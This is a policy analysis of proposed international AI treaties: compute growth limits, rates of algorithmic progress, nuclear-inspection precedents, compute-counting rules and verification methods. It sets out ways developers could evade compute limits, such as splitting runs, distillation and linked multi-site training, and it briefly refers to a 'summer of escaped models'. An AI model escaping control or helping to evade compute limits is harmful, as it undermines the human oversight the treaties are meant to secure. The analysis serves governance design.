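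Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are two versions of a text signed on 9 November at a remote meeting that President Macron organised. The Dutch version names nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign. Nine companies did, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

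The Paris Declaration praises the Call for Control but relies more on national governments. Its signatories promise to comply with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. Some governments could therefore set looser standards than others. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A limit on compute growth would have to be the same everywhere, because the country with the loosest rule would attract the largest training runs.

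Developers who signed also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. A company could use such a mechanism to stop a dangerous run, but the Declaration leaves that decision to the company. It creates no agency and sets no limit on compute. The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA has complained that the text lacks teeth. The French presidency's announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties.

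The word "recognized" in the Declaration leaves room for international rules, because a national authority could recognise standards that an outside body had written. That body might be an international agency or a group of companies. Amodei's proposals in September included coordination among the leading developers on safety standards, and in July Sam Altman had suggested an American-led forum. Companies know their own systems and could agree on technical tests faster than diplomats. But they would also decide how strictly to limit themselves, and governments outside the group would have no vote.

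Trump has chosen a voluntary arrangement for the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Four of the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) did not sign the Paris Declaration. If American auditors develop their own criteria, those four may resist a second set of rules from abroad. But the audit records could later make an international inspector's work easier.

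### The Baruch Plan

States have already rejected a far more powerful agency for a dangerous technology. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an authority that would hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, license and inspect all other nuclear work, and do its own research so that its staff would know as much as any government's scientists.

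States would have had to give up control of an entire industry. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. A treaty would first ban nuclear weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, and discussions on enforcement would follow. Soviet leaders refused to give up the veto or to let an authority with a Western majority manage their industry. At the end of December the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its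 first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, so he might have rejected any plan that would have stopped it, even one milder than Baruch's. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether states would accept inspection alone. Even an agency that wrote a compute limit would demand less than Baruch did, since companies would keep their chips and run their own data centres. Sceptics can draw a stronger lesson from the dispute over who should move first. The United States wanted controls it trusted before it gave up its lead, while the Soviet Union wanted that lead gone before it accepted controls. American limits on chip sales could cause the same deadlock today.

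### Whether a crisis could change their position

Supporters of an agency can reply that governments later accepted much of what they had refused in 1946. The IAEA opened eleven years after Baruch's speech, and in 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the NPT, under which most other countries would accept inspections. Fear helped change their minds. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

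The test ban shows that a crisis can lead governments to accept a limit, but they may accept only what they can check without inspectors. The ban left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both accepted a ban on the other tests, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. In 1972 they agreed to limit how many missile launchers each could have and relied on their own satellites to check. The United States and China might likewise agree on a compute limit without creating an agency. However, while satellites can find a large data centre, they cannot measure the size of the training runs inside it.

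Governments followed a similar order after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Within six months they adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them. A broader Convention on Nuclear Safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on states reviewing one another's reports instead of on compulsory inspections. Warnings are much easier to agree on than controls because governments give up very little by sending them.

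The incident channel of September 2026 fits this pattern. The agreement followed a summer of escaped models, and the White House announced it only twelve days after Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. But Trump still refused to slow down, and some nuclear crises led to no agreement for years. Waiting for a worse accident would also be dangerous. Nuclear powers had time to negotiate after the Cuban missile crisis because they had avoided war, but a serious loss of control over AI might not leave that time.

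Further statements that AI should remain under human control would be poor evidence of a shift, since Trump and Xi can make them without changing anything. A written definition of the incidents that each country must report would be a modest advance. An exchange of figures for their largest training runs, made through the two governments' dialogue, would be better evidence, because a limit requires that information. An American offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections, or a Chinese offer to open data centres if the United States did the same, would be stronger still, because it would address the dispute over who moves first.

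Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the group in 2027. Domestic politics could also change American policy. The Republicans lost ground in the November elections, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, VOA reports. But a new president would face the same rivalry with China, and a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

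## How often the limit would have to change

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a compute growth allowance, their choice of agency would depend partly on how long the number in the treaty remained a suitable limit. Supporters of an agency that only inspects want states to settle on a formula once, while supporters of a rule-setting agency expect any formula to go out of date. Who is right depends mainly on how fast developers are adding compute and how fast better methods are reducing the compute they need.

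### Growth in compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research institute Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026). That is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same rate and calculates that, if it lasted until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* assumed growth of only 0.5 OOM in 2023, so the gap between its limit and actual growth has been widening faster than its author expected.

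Growth in training compute could slow. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI thinks that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips instead. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

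### Gains from better methods

Researchers measure the gain from better algorithms and data by how much less compute a given capability needs each year. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers 2012 to 2023, is a threefold reduction per year.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. It uses the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It measures how much capability rises with compute within a family of models that share the same methods, then attributes any further rise at the frontier to better methods. In its equation, a model's capability is k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed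 for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The study's central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of 5.9.

That result is fragile because only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to measure k. The estimated gain is fourfold a year from the Llama 2 data and twentyfold from the Llama 3.1 data. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

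MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. It tracks the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them, and finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. This "catch-up" progress, which follows the first achievement of a capability, matters for a limit because it determines how soon a smaller developer could train a dangerous model. The author expects the compute needed to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

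In February 2026, Ho revised his best guess to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, contains no later estimate of the rate. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from August (Barnett 2026), cites a range of 3 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, two to six, and Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was also lower, at about four, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

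The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and partly because models outgrow the tests within a year or two. A deeper problem is that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP it could be only twentyfold, less than the gain from Moore's law over the same period. Much of the gain that researchers credited to new methods may therefore have come from the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without that growth.

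If this is right, a limit on compute would also slow the gains from better methods, and the estimates above are too high for a world under a treaty. But the experiments behind the finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute in a frontier run. Ho finds the argument plausible but notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is probably an easier explanation for this.

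### Five years under a fixed limit

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may have used more. If a treaty took this as its baseline and allowed growth of 58% a year, the limit after five years would be 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Without the limit, if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 300 times the limit. Even if training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the largest run would be about ten times the limit, so the treaty would still restrain developers.

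A limit of 58% a year on the growth of physical compute would restrain capability much less than it restrains physical compute. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.58 × 3, or about 4.8-fold a year, nearly as fast as physical compute grows today. Suppose the negotiators accept this because growth without the treaty would be faster still, and they choose 58% so that effective compute will grow 4.8-fold a year.

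If methods turn out to improve sixfold a year, the limit on physical compute would have to shrink by about 21% a year, instead of growing by 58%, to hold effective compute to the same pace. After one year the limit should be 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the treaty would allow 7.9 × 10²⁶, twice as much. This ratio would double every year, so after five years the limit would be 32 times too high. If methods improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the limit would be twice too high after only seven months.

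A stricter treaty might let effective compute grow by only 58% a year, as *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit on physical compute would fall to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years, less than it took to train GPT-4. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the limit would fall to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, an amount a hundred good chips could perform in six months. Barnett warns that as the necessary compute falls, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and that if a single consumer chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

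Lowering the limit also makes it cheaper to break. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued while the limit fell by 21% a year, a training run at the limit would after five years cost about 4% of what it cost when the treaty began.

### The same correction under three mandates

Suppose the agency establishes after a year that methods are improving sixfold a year. Member states would need to halve the limit at once and change its yearly growth from +0.2 to −0.1 orders of magnitude.

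If the agency could only inspect, a government would have to propose an amendment for all the parties to vote on, and any of them could then refuse it by not ratifying. This would probably take several years. The halving would be especially hard to agree on because companies would already have planned their next runs around the old figure.

If the agency could set rules as ICAO does, its specialists would propose the new limit and its council would vote on it. That could take from a few months to the usual two years, and any state could then opt out.

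Under the illustrative clause for a divided mandate, the parties would vote on the agency's recommendation, and the United States and China could each block it. If the recommendation passed, it would bind every party starting on the 1 January that falls six to eighteen months after the vote.

However, the clause lets the parties choose only a rate between 0.1 and 0.3 OOM, and this correction needs −0.1. If they chose the lowest permitted rate, the error would still grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. They could get around this by changing the counting rule so that each operation with the improved methods counts double. That change needs the same vote, but a government could reasonably complain that it evades the floor its parliament ratified. A wider range would avoid the dispute, but to cover fiftyfold gains, the floor would have to permit a tenfold cut every year, and a parliament that ratified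 such a range would have little idea what it was accepting.

### How long real changes have taken

The table compares changes to existing international rules. The last column shows how much too high the limit in the example would be after the same delay if the error doubled every year.

| Change | Time taken | Who had to follow it | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO: new CORSIA baseline after the pandemic began | About 4 months, to the Council's decision in 2020 | States in the scheme | 1.3 times |
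| Montreal Protocol: tighter percentage for HCFCs | At least 14 months from proposal to effect, 1995–1996 | All parties | 2.2 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Novichok agents added after the Salisbury attack | 27 months, 2018–2020 | All members | 4.8 times |
| ICAO: routine tracking of airliners after flight MH370 disappeared | 4 years and 8 months, 2014–2018 | States that did not file a difference | 25 times |
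| IAEA: Model Additional Protocol after the discovery in Iraq | 6 years to agree on the text, 1991–1997 | Only states that adopted it | 64 times |
| Montreal Protocol: amendment to add HFCs | About 10 years from the first proposals, 2009–2019 | Only states that ratified it | About 1,000 times |

The times are not strictly comparable, because some are measured from an accident and others from a formal proposal. They also depend on how much governments wanted the change. The fastest change loosened a limit on an industry in trouble, whereas the correction in the example would tighten a limit. The best precedent for tightening is the HCFC adjustment, but it was much smaller. Changes to institutions can take longer than anything in the table. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved a larger Board of Governors, and 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

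An agency would also need time to notice a change in the speed of AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in speed and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But the method also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the speed had not changed. On real data, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. A government that opposed a tighter limit could cite the false alarms and ask for another six months of evidence.

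### Formulas that adjust themselves

States could instead write the adjustments into the treaty. If negotiators expect methods to improve sixfold a year, they can schedule a cut of 21% a year from the start. A schedule works well for predictable trends, and it would let companies plan years ahead. It needs no vote, so a deadlock between Washington and Beijing would not stop it. But it depends on the forecast, and even a reasonable forecast, like the threefold gains in the example, can be wrong.

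A formula could instead tie the limit to the largest model trained so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a "frontier-connected" threshold, under which a regulator might require extra reporting for any new model within one order of magnitude of the largest existing one. This works for reporting because the threshold keeps up with the leading developers without anyone revising it. It would fail as a limit on growth, because breaking the limit would raise it. If each year's limit were 58% above the largest run so far, a company that illegally trained a model ten times too large would raise the next limit tenfold for everyone.

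The most promising version would tie the limit to measured gains from better methods. To keep effective compute growing 4.8-fold a year, each year's limit would be the previous one multiplied by 4.8 and divided by the latest measured gain. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimates above produce these limits for the following year:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Next year's limit (FLOP) |
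|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026, low end | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, best guess | 10 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, expected value | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, high end | 50 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

Within Ho's 80% interval, the limit varies by a factor of 25, or seven years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. The formula is automatic, but someone has to choose the estimate that goes into it. Even a technical choice, such as whether to calibrate on Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, would change the limit fivefold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concedes that a power to revise thresholds quickly does not settle how an expert panel would choose the new figure. Missing data is one of the main causes of the uncertainty, so an agency that received confidential declarations of training compute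 could narrow the range considerably, though it would still have to decide which capabilities to measure.

New kinds of training are harder to anticipate. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the early gain in efficiency was roughly tenfold on some tests of science and mathematics. Ho and colleagues made a forecast using only earlier models, and it would have underestimated the following year's progress. In the example, a tenfold gain equals five years of permitted growth. A formula that averaged gains over several years would respond too slowly to such a jump, while one that used only the last few months would often respond to noise.

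The rule for counting compute can also become outdated. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. As developers shift compute to those later stages, the narrower rule would miss a growing share of it.

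Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that increasing this compute tenfold is worth about 0.7 OOM of training compute. If a developer trained a model at the limit and then gave it a hundred times more compute per question, it might perform like a model trained with 25 times as much compute. That gain would equal seven years of the allowance, with no increase in training compute.

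The rule is rough, because extra time helps much more with mathematics and programming than with many other tasks, and some techniques stop improving results after a certain point. Ord considers including this compute in the threshold but sees a serious difficulty, because the limit would then depend on how customers use a model as well as how developers made it, and two customers could use the same model very differently. Barnett is a little more hopeful, since dangerous amounts of this compute might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

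Governments could reduce how often the limit needs correcting by banning research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. But checking compliance might mean tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which is more intrusive than counting chips. This monitoring would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

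A treaty could also use a deliberately pessimistic formula, such as one that assumes tenfold gains and cuts the limit by about half each year unless the parties vote for a looser one. The limit would then tighten by default, and cautious governments would not need their rivals' consent. However, governments that want faster growth would be less willing to sign, and if gains turned out to be only threefold, the limit would be more than three times too strict after a year.

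The EU's experience suggests that governments would press for changes that help their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to ease the burden on their companies. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold that is meant to catch dangerous capabilities, but a threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models should rise as the frontier moves. A formula cannot determine which of these changes to make. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes adjusting the threshold dynamically, but through regular reviews by regulators and expert groups.

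## Whether inspection can be kept apart from rule-making

Before an agency's inspectors can report that a training run was too large, someone has to decide which operations belong to the run, how precisely to measure them and how big a discrepancy matters. If the agency makes these decisions, it writes part of the rule, whereas an agency that only inspects should leave every decision about the limit to governments.

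### How the IAEA decides what to look for

Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors should detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time. The agreement defines neither the quantity nor the time, so the IAEA supplied both. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, hence the estimate of ten weapons.

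These figures are disputed. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and in the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its figures to about an eighth. A cut would require inspectors to measure more accurately and visit more often, but it would not change what the NPT forbids, since diverting even 1 kg for a weapon is already a breach.

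The IAEA also decides how quickly it must detect a diversion. It starts from the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which it puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that, under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally check highly enriched material every month. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that longer detection times may be acceptable in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The agency's judgement can therefore lead to different inspections for two states with the same stocks and treaty obligations.

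The IAEA decides how closely to inspect, but states kept more control over what the system covers. If the agency's Board adds a material to the list, the addition applies to a state with an INFCIRC/153 agreement only once that state accepts it.

A compute inspectorate would need similar numbers. The illustrative clause sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an agency that wanted to detect any hidden computation of at least a tenth of that limit within six months would have to watch every site with about 16,000 chips or more. If it looked only for computations of at least half the limit, the threshold would rise to about 80,000 chips. The treaty would be the same in both cases, but inspectors would visit a data centre with 50,000 chips only under the stricter choice.

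### The dispute over Code 3.1

The IAEA's long dispute with Iran is partly about when a state has to declare a new facility. Iran's parliament ratified the country's safeguards agreement, but the practical details are in separate Subsidiary Arrangements, which parliaments do not have to ratify. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, explains that one of these details, Code 3.1, originally required states to declare a facility at least 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material. This left the IAEA too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s it changed the code to require states to declare a facility as soon as they decided to build it.

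The agency needed each state's agreement to the new version. Iran agreed in February 2003, in an exchange of letters, soon after its secret enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old version because its parliament had never ratified the new one. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangements alone and that the safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending them. Acton points out that the parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran regularly accepted other changes without asking parliament.

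In September 2009 Iran declared another enrichment plant, which it had been building in secret near Qom. The plant held no nuclear material yet, so Iran could claim to have declared it in time under the old code, but the declaration came far too late under the new one. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal", while the IAEA's Director General said Iran had violated its obligations.

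Iran applied the new code again under the JCPOA but stopped on 23 February 2021. IRNA (2024) reported that Iran's government regards the code as a voluntary measure that it was free to end after the United States left the deal. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Director General calls the code a legal obligation and writes that no other state with this type of agreement and significant nuclear activities fails to apply it. The IAEA's Board took the same view in June 2026, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The agency has received no early design information about the new reactors Iran has announced.

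Iran had accepted this rule, so the IAEA did not impose it, and other states have kept to it. But the agency wrote the change, and whether a secret enrichment plant was legal came to depend on it.

A compute treaty would also need a deadline for declaring new data centres. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a deadline of 180 days before first use would make its owner declare it before construction began. A 30-day deadline would leave inspectors only a month. The EU's AI Act raises the same question of timing for training runs. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, before the run starts.

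### What belongs to a training run

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP contain the most detailed official rules for counting compute. They are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A growth allowance would need an answer to each question the guidelines cover.

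Developers train models in stages and often resume from a saved copy months later. If each stage counted as a separate run, a company could split any project into parts that each stay under the limit. The Commission avoids this by adding up the compute used for each model before its release. However, Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. If the count never resets, years of small updates could push a model over the limit.

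Rules also differ on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. The Commission counts it, along with the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges into the new one. But it doesn't count the training of a "parent" model used only for distillation, in which the new model learns from the parent's answers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the same omission in an industry group's recommendations a loophole, and would count all the compute a project used in developing the final system.

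A 2023 proposal goes further and would count every computation in a model's history back to before September 2021, including the compute used to train any model that wrote part of the training data, and the models behind that one. Developers would not have to trace their inputs if they started from random numbers and data that provably existed before that date. This way of counting would close the distillation loophole, but the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A company that trained on recent web pages might have to count the compute of several large models, and so might all its competitors. Someone would have to decide how much of this text a developer could ignore.

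In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute from N, the number of active parameters (the values that training adjusts), and T, the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the attempts. Generating the attempts takes about 2NT operations, comparing them with a reference model takes another 2NT, and updating the model takes 6NT. Counting all three steps therefore gives 10NT, which is 67% more than counting only the updates. That difference is larger than a year's growth at 58%. Running the grader also takes compute, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, counts the 32 chips that scored answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

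The Commission counts synthetic data, which other models generate, including the samples that the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Industry lobbyists have asked for synthetic data not to be counted, arguing that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, so a developer could perhaps avoid the count by publishing its data.

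Chips can calculate in different number formats, and shorter formats are faster but less precise. The Commission counts all operations equally, whereas the 2023 proposal would count a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 of a standard operation and a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2. A developer who switched from 16 bits to 4 could then perform 71% more operations under the same limit, again more than a year's growth. The proposal describes these weights as negotiable and suggests basing them on tests of how well models train in each format. The agency's engineers would largely determine the weights if they ran those tests.

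A single run can also use several data centres that exchange updates. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and two sites in different countries each perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model. Each government sees a lawful run, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds the limit. The treaty would have to count the work at both sites as one run and make at least one of the governments responsible for it.

### One project under three counting rules

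The figures in this example are invented. A company trains a model in 2028, when the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, using synthetic data from a larger model that it trained before the treaty began. The "updates only" column counts the computation that adjusts the new model's parameters. The "direct work" column roughly follows the European Commission's approach, and "full history" adds the computation used to train the larger model. Amounts are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit is 10.

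| Computation | Updates only | Direct work | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating and comparing attempts | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generating synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training the larger model | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
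| Total | 7.7 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Result | Legal | Legal | Breach |

The company still has almost a quarter of its allowance left if only updates count, but if the full history counts, it is 55% over the limit and nearly a year ahead of schedule. An agency that could choose between these rules could double the count for this project without changing the yearly growth rate.

### Measurement error

Even under an agreed counting rule, the total is uncertain. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so a run that a company reports at 10²⁷ FLOP could be between 0.7 × 10²⁷ and 1.3 × 10²⁷. The top of this range is 86% above the bottom. The treaty's limit rises by 58% a year, so two runs of the same reported size could differ by as much as the limit rises in 16 months.

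The agency would need a policy for doubtful cases. If it reported a breach only when the whole range of an estimate was above the limit, a developer could carry out a run with a central estimate 43% over the limit, about nine months ahead of schedule. If it required the whole range to be below the limit, the highest permitted central estimate would be 23% under it, about seven months behind schedule. The choice of inspection policy would therefore shift the effective limit by more than a year's growth.

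Much of the error can come from average utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a developer actually achieves. Under the Commission's hardware method, the developer multiplies this share by the number of chips, the time they ran and their peak speed. Inspectors could check the other three fairly easily. The developers of *Thomson* put utilisation at 85%, give or take 1.2 points, for continued pre-training, but at 35%, give or take 16.5 points, for one stage of reinforcement learning.

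Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second spend 100 days on reinforcement learning. At 35% utilisation they perform 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the margin of 16.5 points allows anything from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶. The top of that range is 2.8 times the bottom, a difference of more than two years of growth. The Thomson figures come from training a small model, and its developers used them to estimate the compute for a larger one. A company that kept detailed logs of the run itself could probably make a more precise estimate.

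Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared total by measuring compute in two ways. For many language models, the compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so inspectors could compare this figure with the total from the hardware. But they would need details of the model that companies often keep secret.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would amount to 80 kg a year, or ten "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as material accounts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether the combined evidence is good enough.

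### What inspectors could verify

Better instruments would leave the agency with less to judge. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and rates the feasibility of three of them as high, medium or low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. The table combines examples from both.

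| Method | What it could show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public sources, such as company announcements and shipping data | Which sites and developers to investigate | High |
| Voluntary reports | The compute that developers choose to disclose | Medium |
| Compulsory register of chips and other hardware | How much a site could compute | Low |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | How long customers used which chips | Deployable |
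| Electricity monitoring | Whether a site is running a large workload | Deployable as a rough check |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Deployable if the operator cooperates |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations the chips performed | Needs research |

Krawec considers a chip register a sound idea, but it has a low rating because no central body yet has the power to demand the reports. A compute treaty could create such a body, and inspectors could then visit sites and count the chips without new technology.

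The methods that are ready for use reveal only part of what the chips have computed. Cloud companies' records do not cover data centres that developers run themselves, and nobody combines the records of different providers. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by its electricity use, and no published study has measured how often this method would give false alarms. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training.

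Meters in the chips would provide the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track operations, but the company designed them for debugging, not for detecting cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The paper finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

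For several years, inspectors would therefore have to infer the size of many runs from indirect evidence, which leaves more room for judgement than reading a meter. A reliable meter would remove most of the measurement error. But its designers would have to decide which operations it counts, so they would be building a counting rule into the hardware.

### Keeping the definitions with states

Supporters of an agency that only inspects can reply that the treaty should settle the definitions in a technical annex. Negotiators could settle many of them this way, by fixing the weight of each number format, treating linked sites as one run, and deciding how much error to allow and who gets the benefit of the doubt. The agency could not then change the limit by revising its position on these points.

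But an annex cannot anticipate every new training method. The Commission concluded that it could not list precisely and exhaustively what to count, because the methods vary so much and change so quickly. It instead adopted a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and warned that its list of exceptions might change. A general rule covers new methods, but somebody has to interpret how it applies to them.

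Erben and colleagues prefer to count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. This leaves less to interpret, but some cases are still unclear. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating an attempt does not change the parameters, but the update depends on it. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before several companies released reasoning models.

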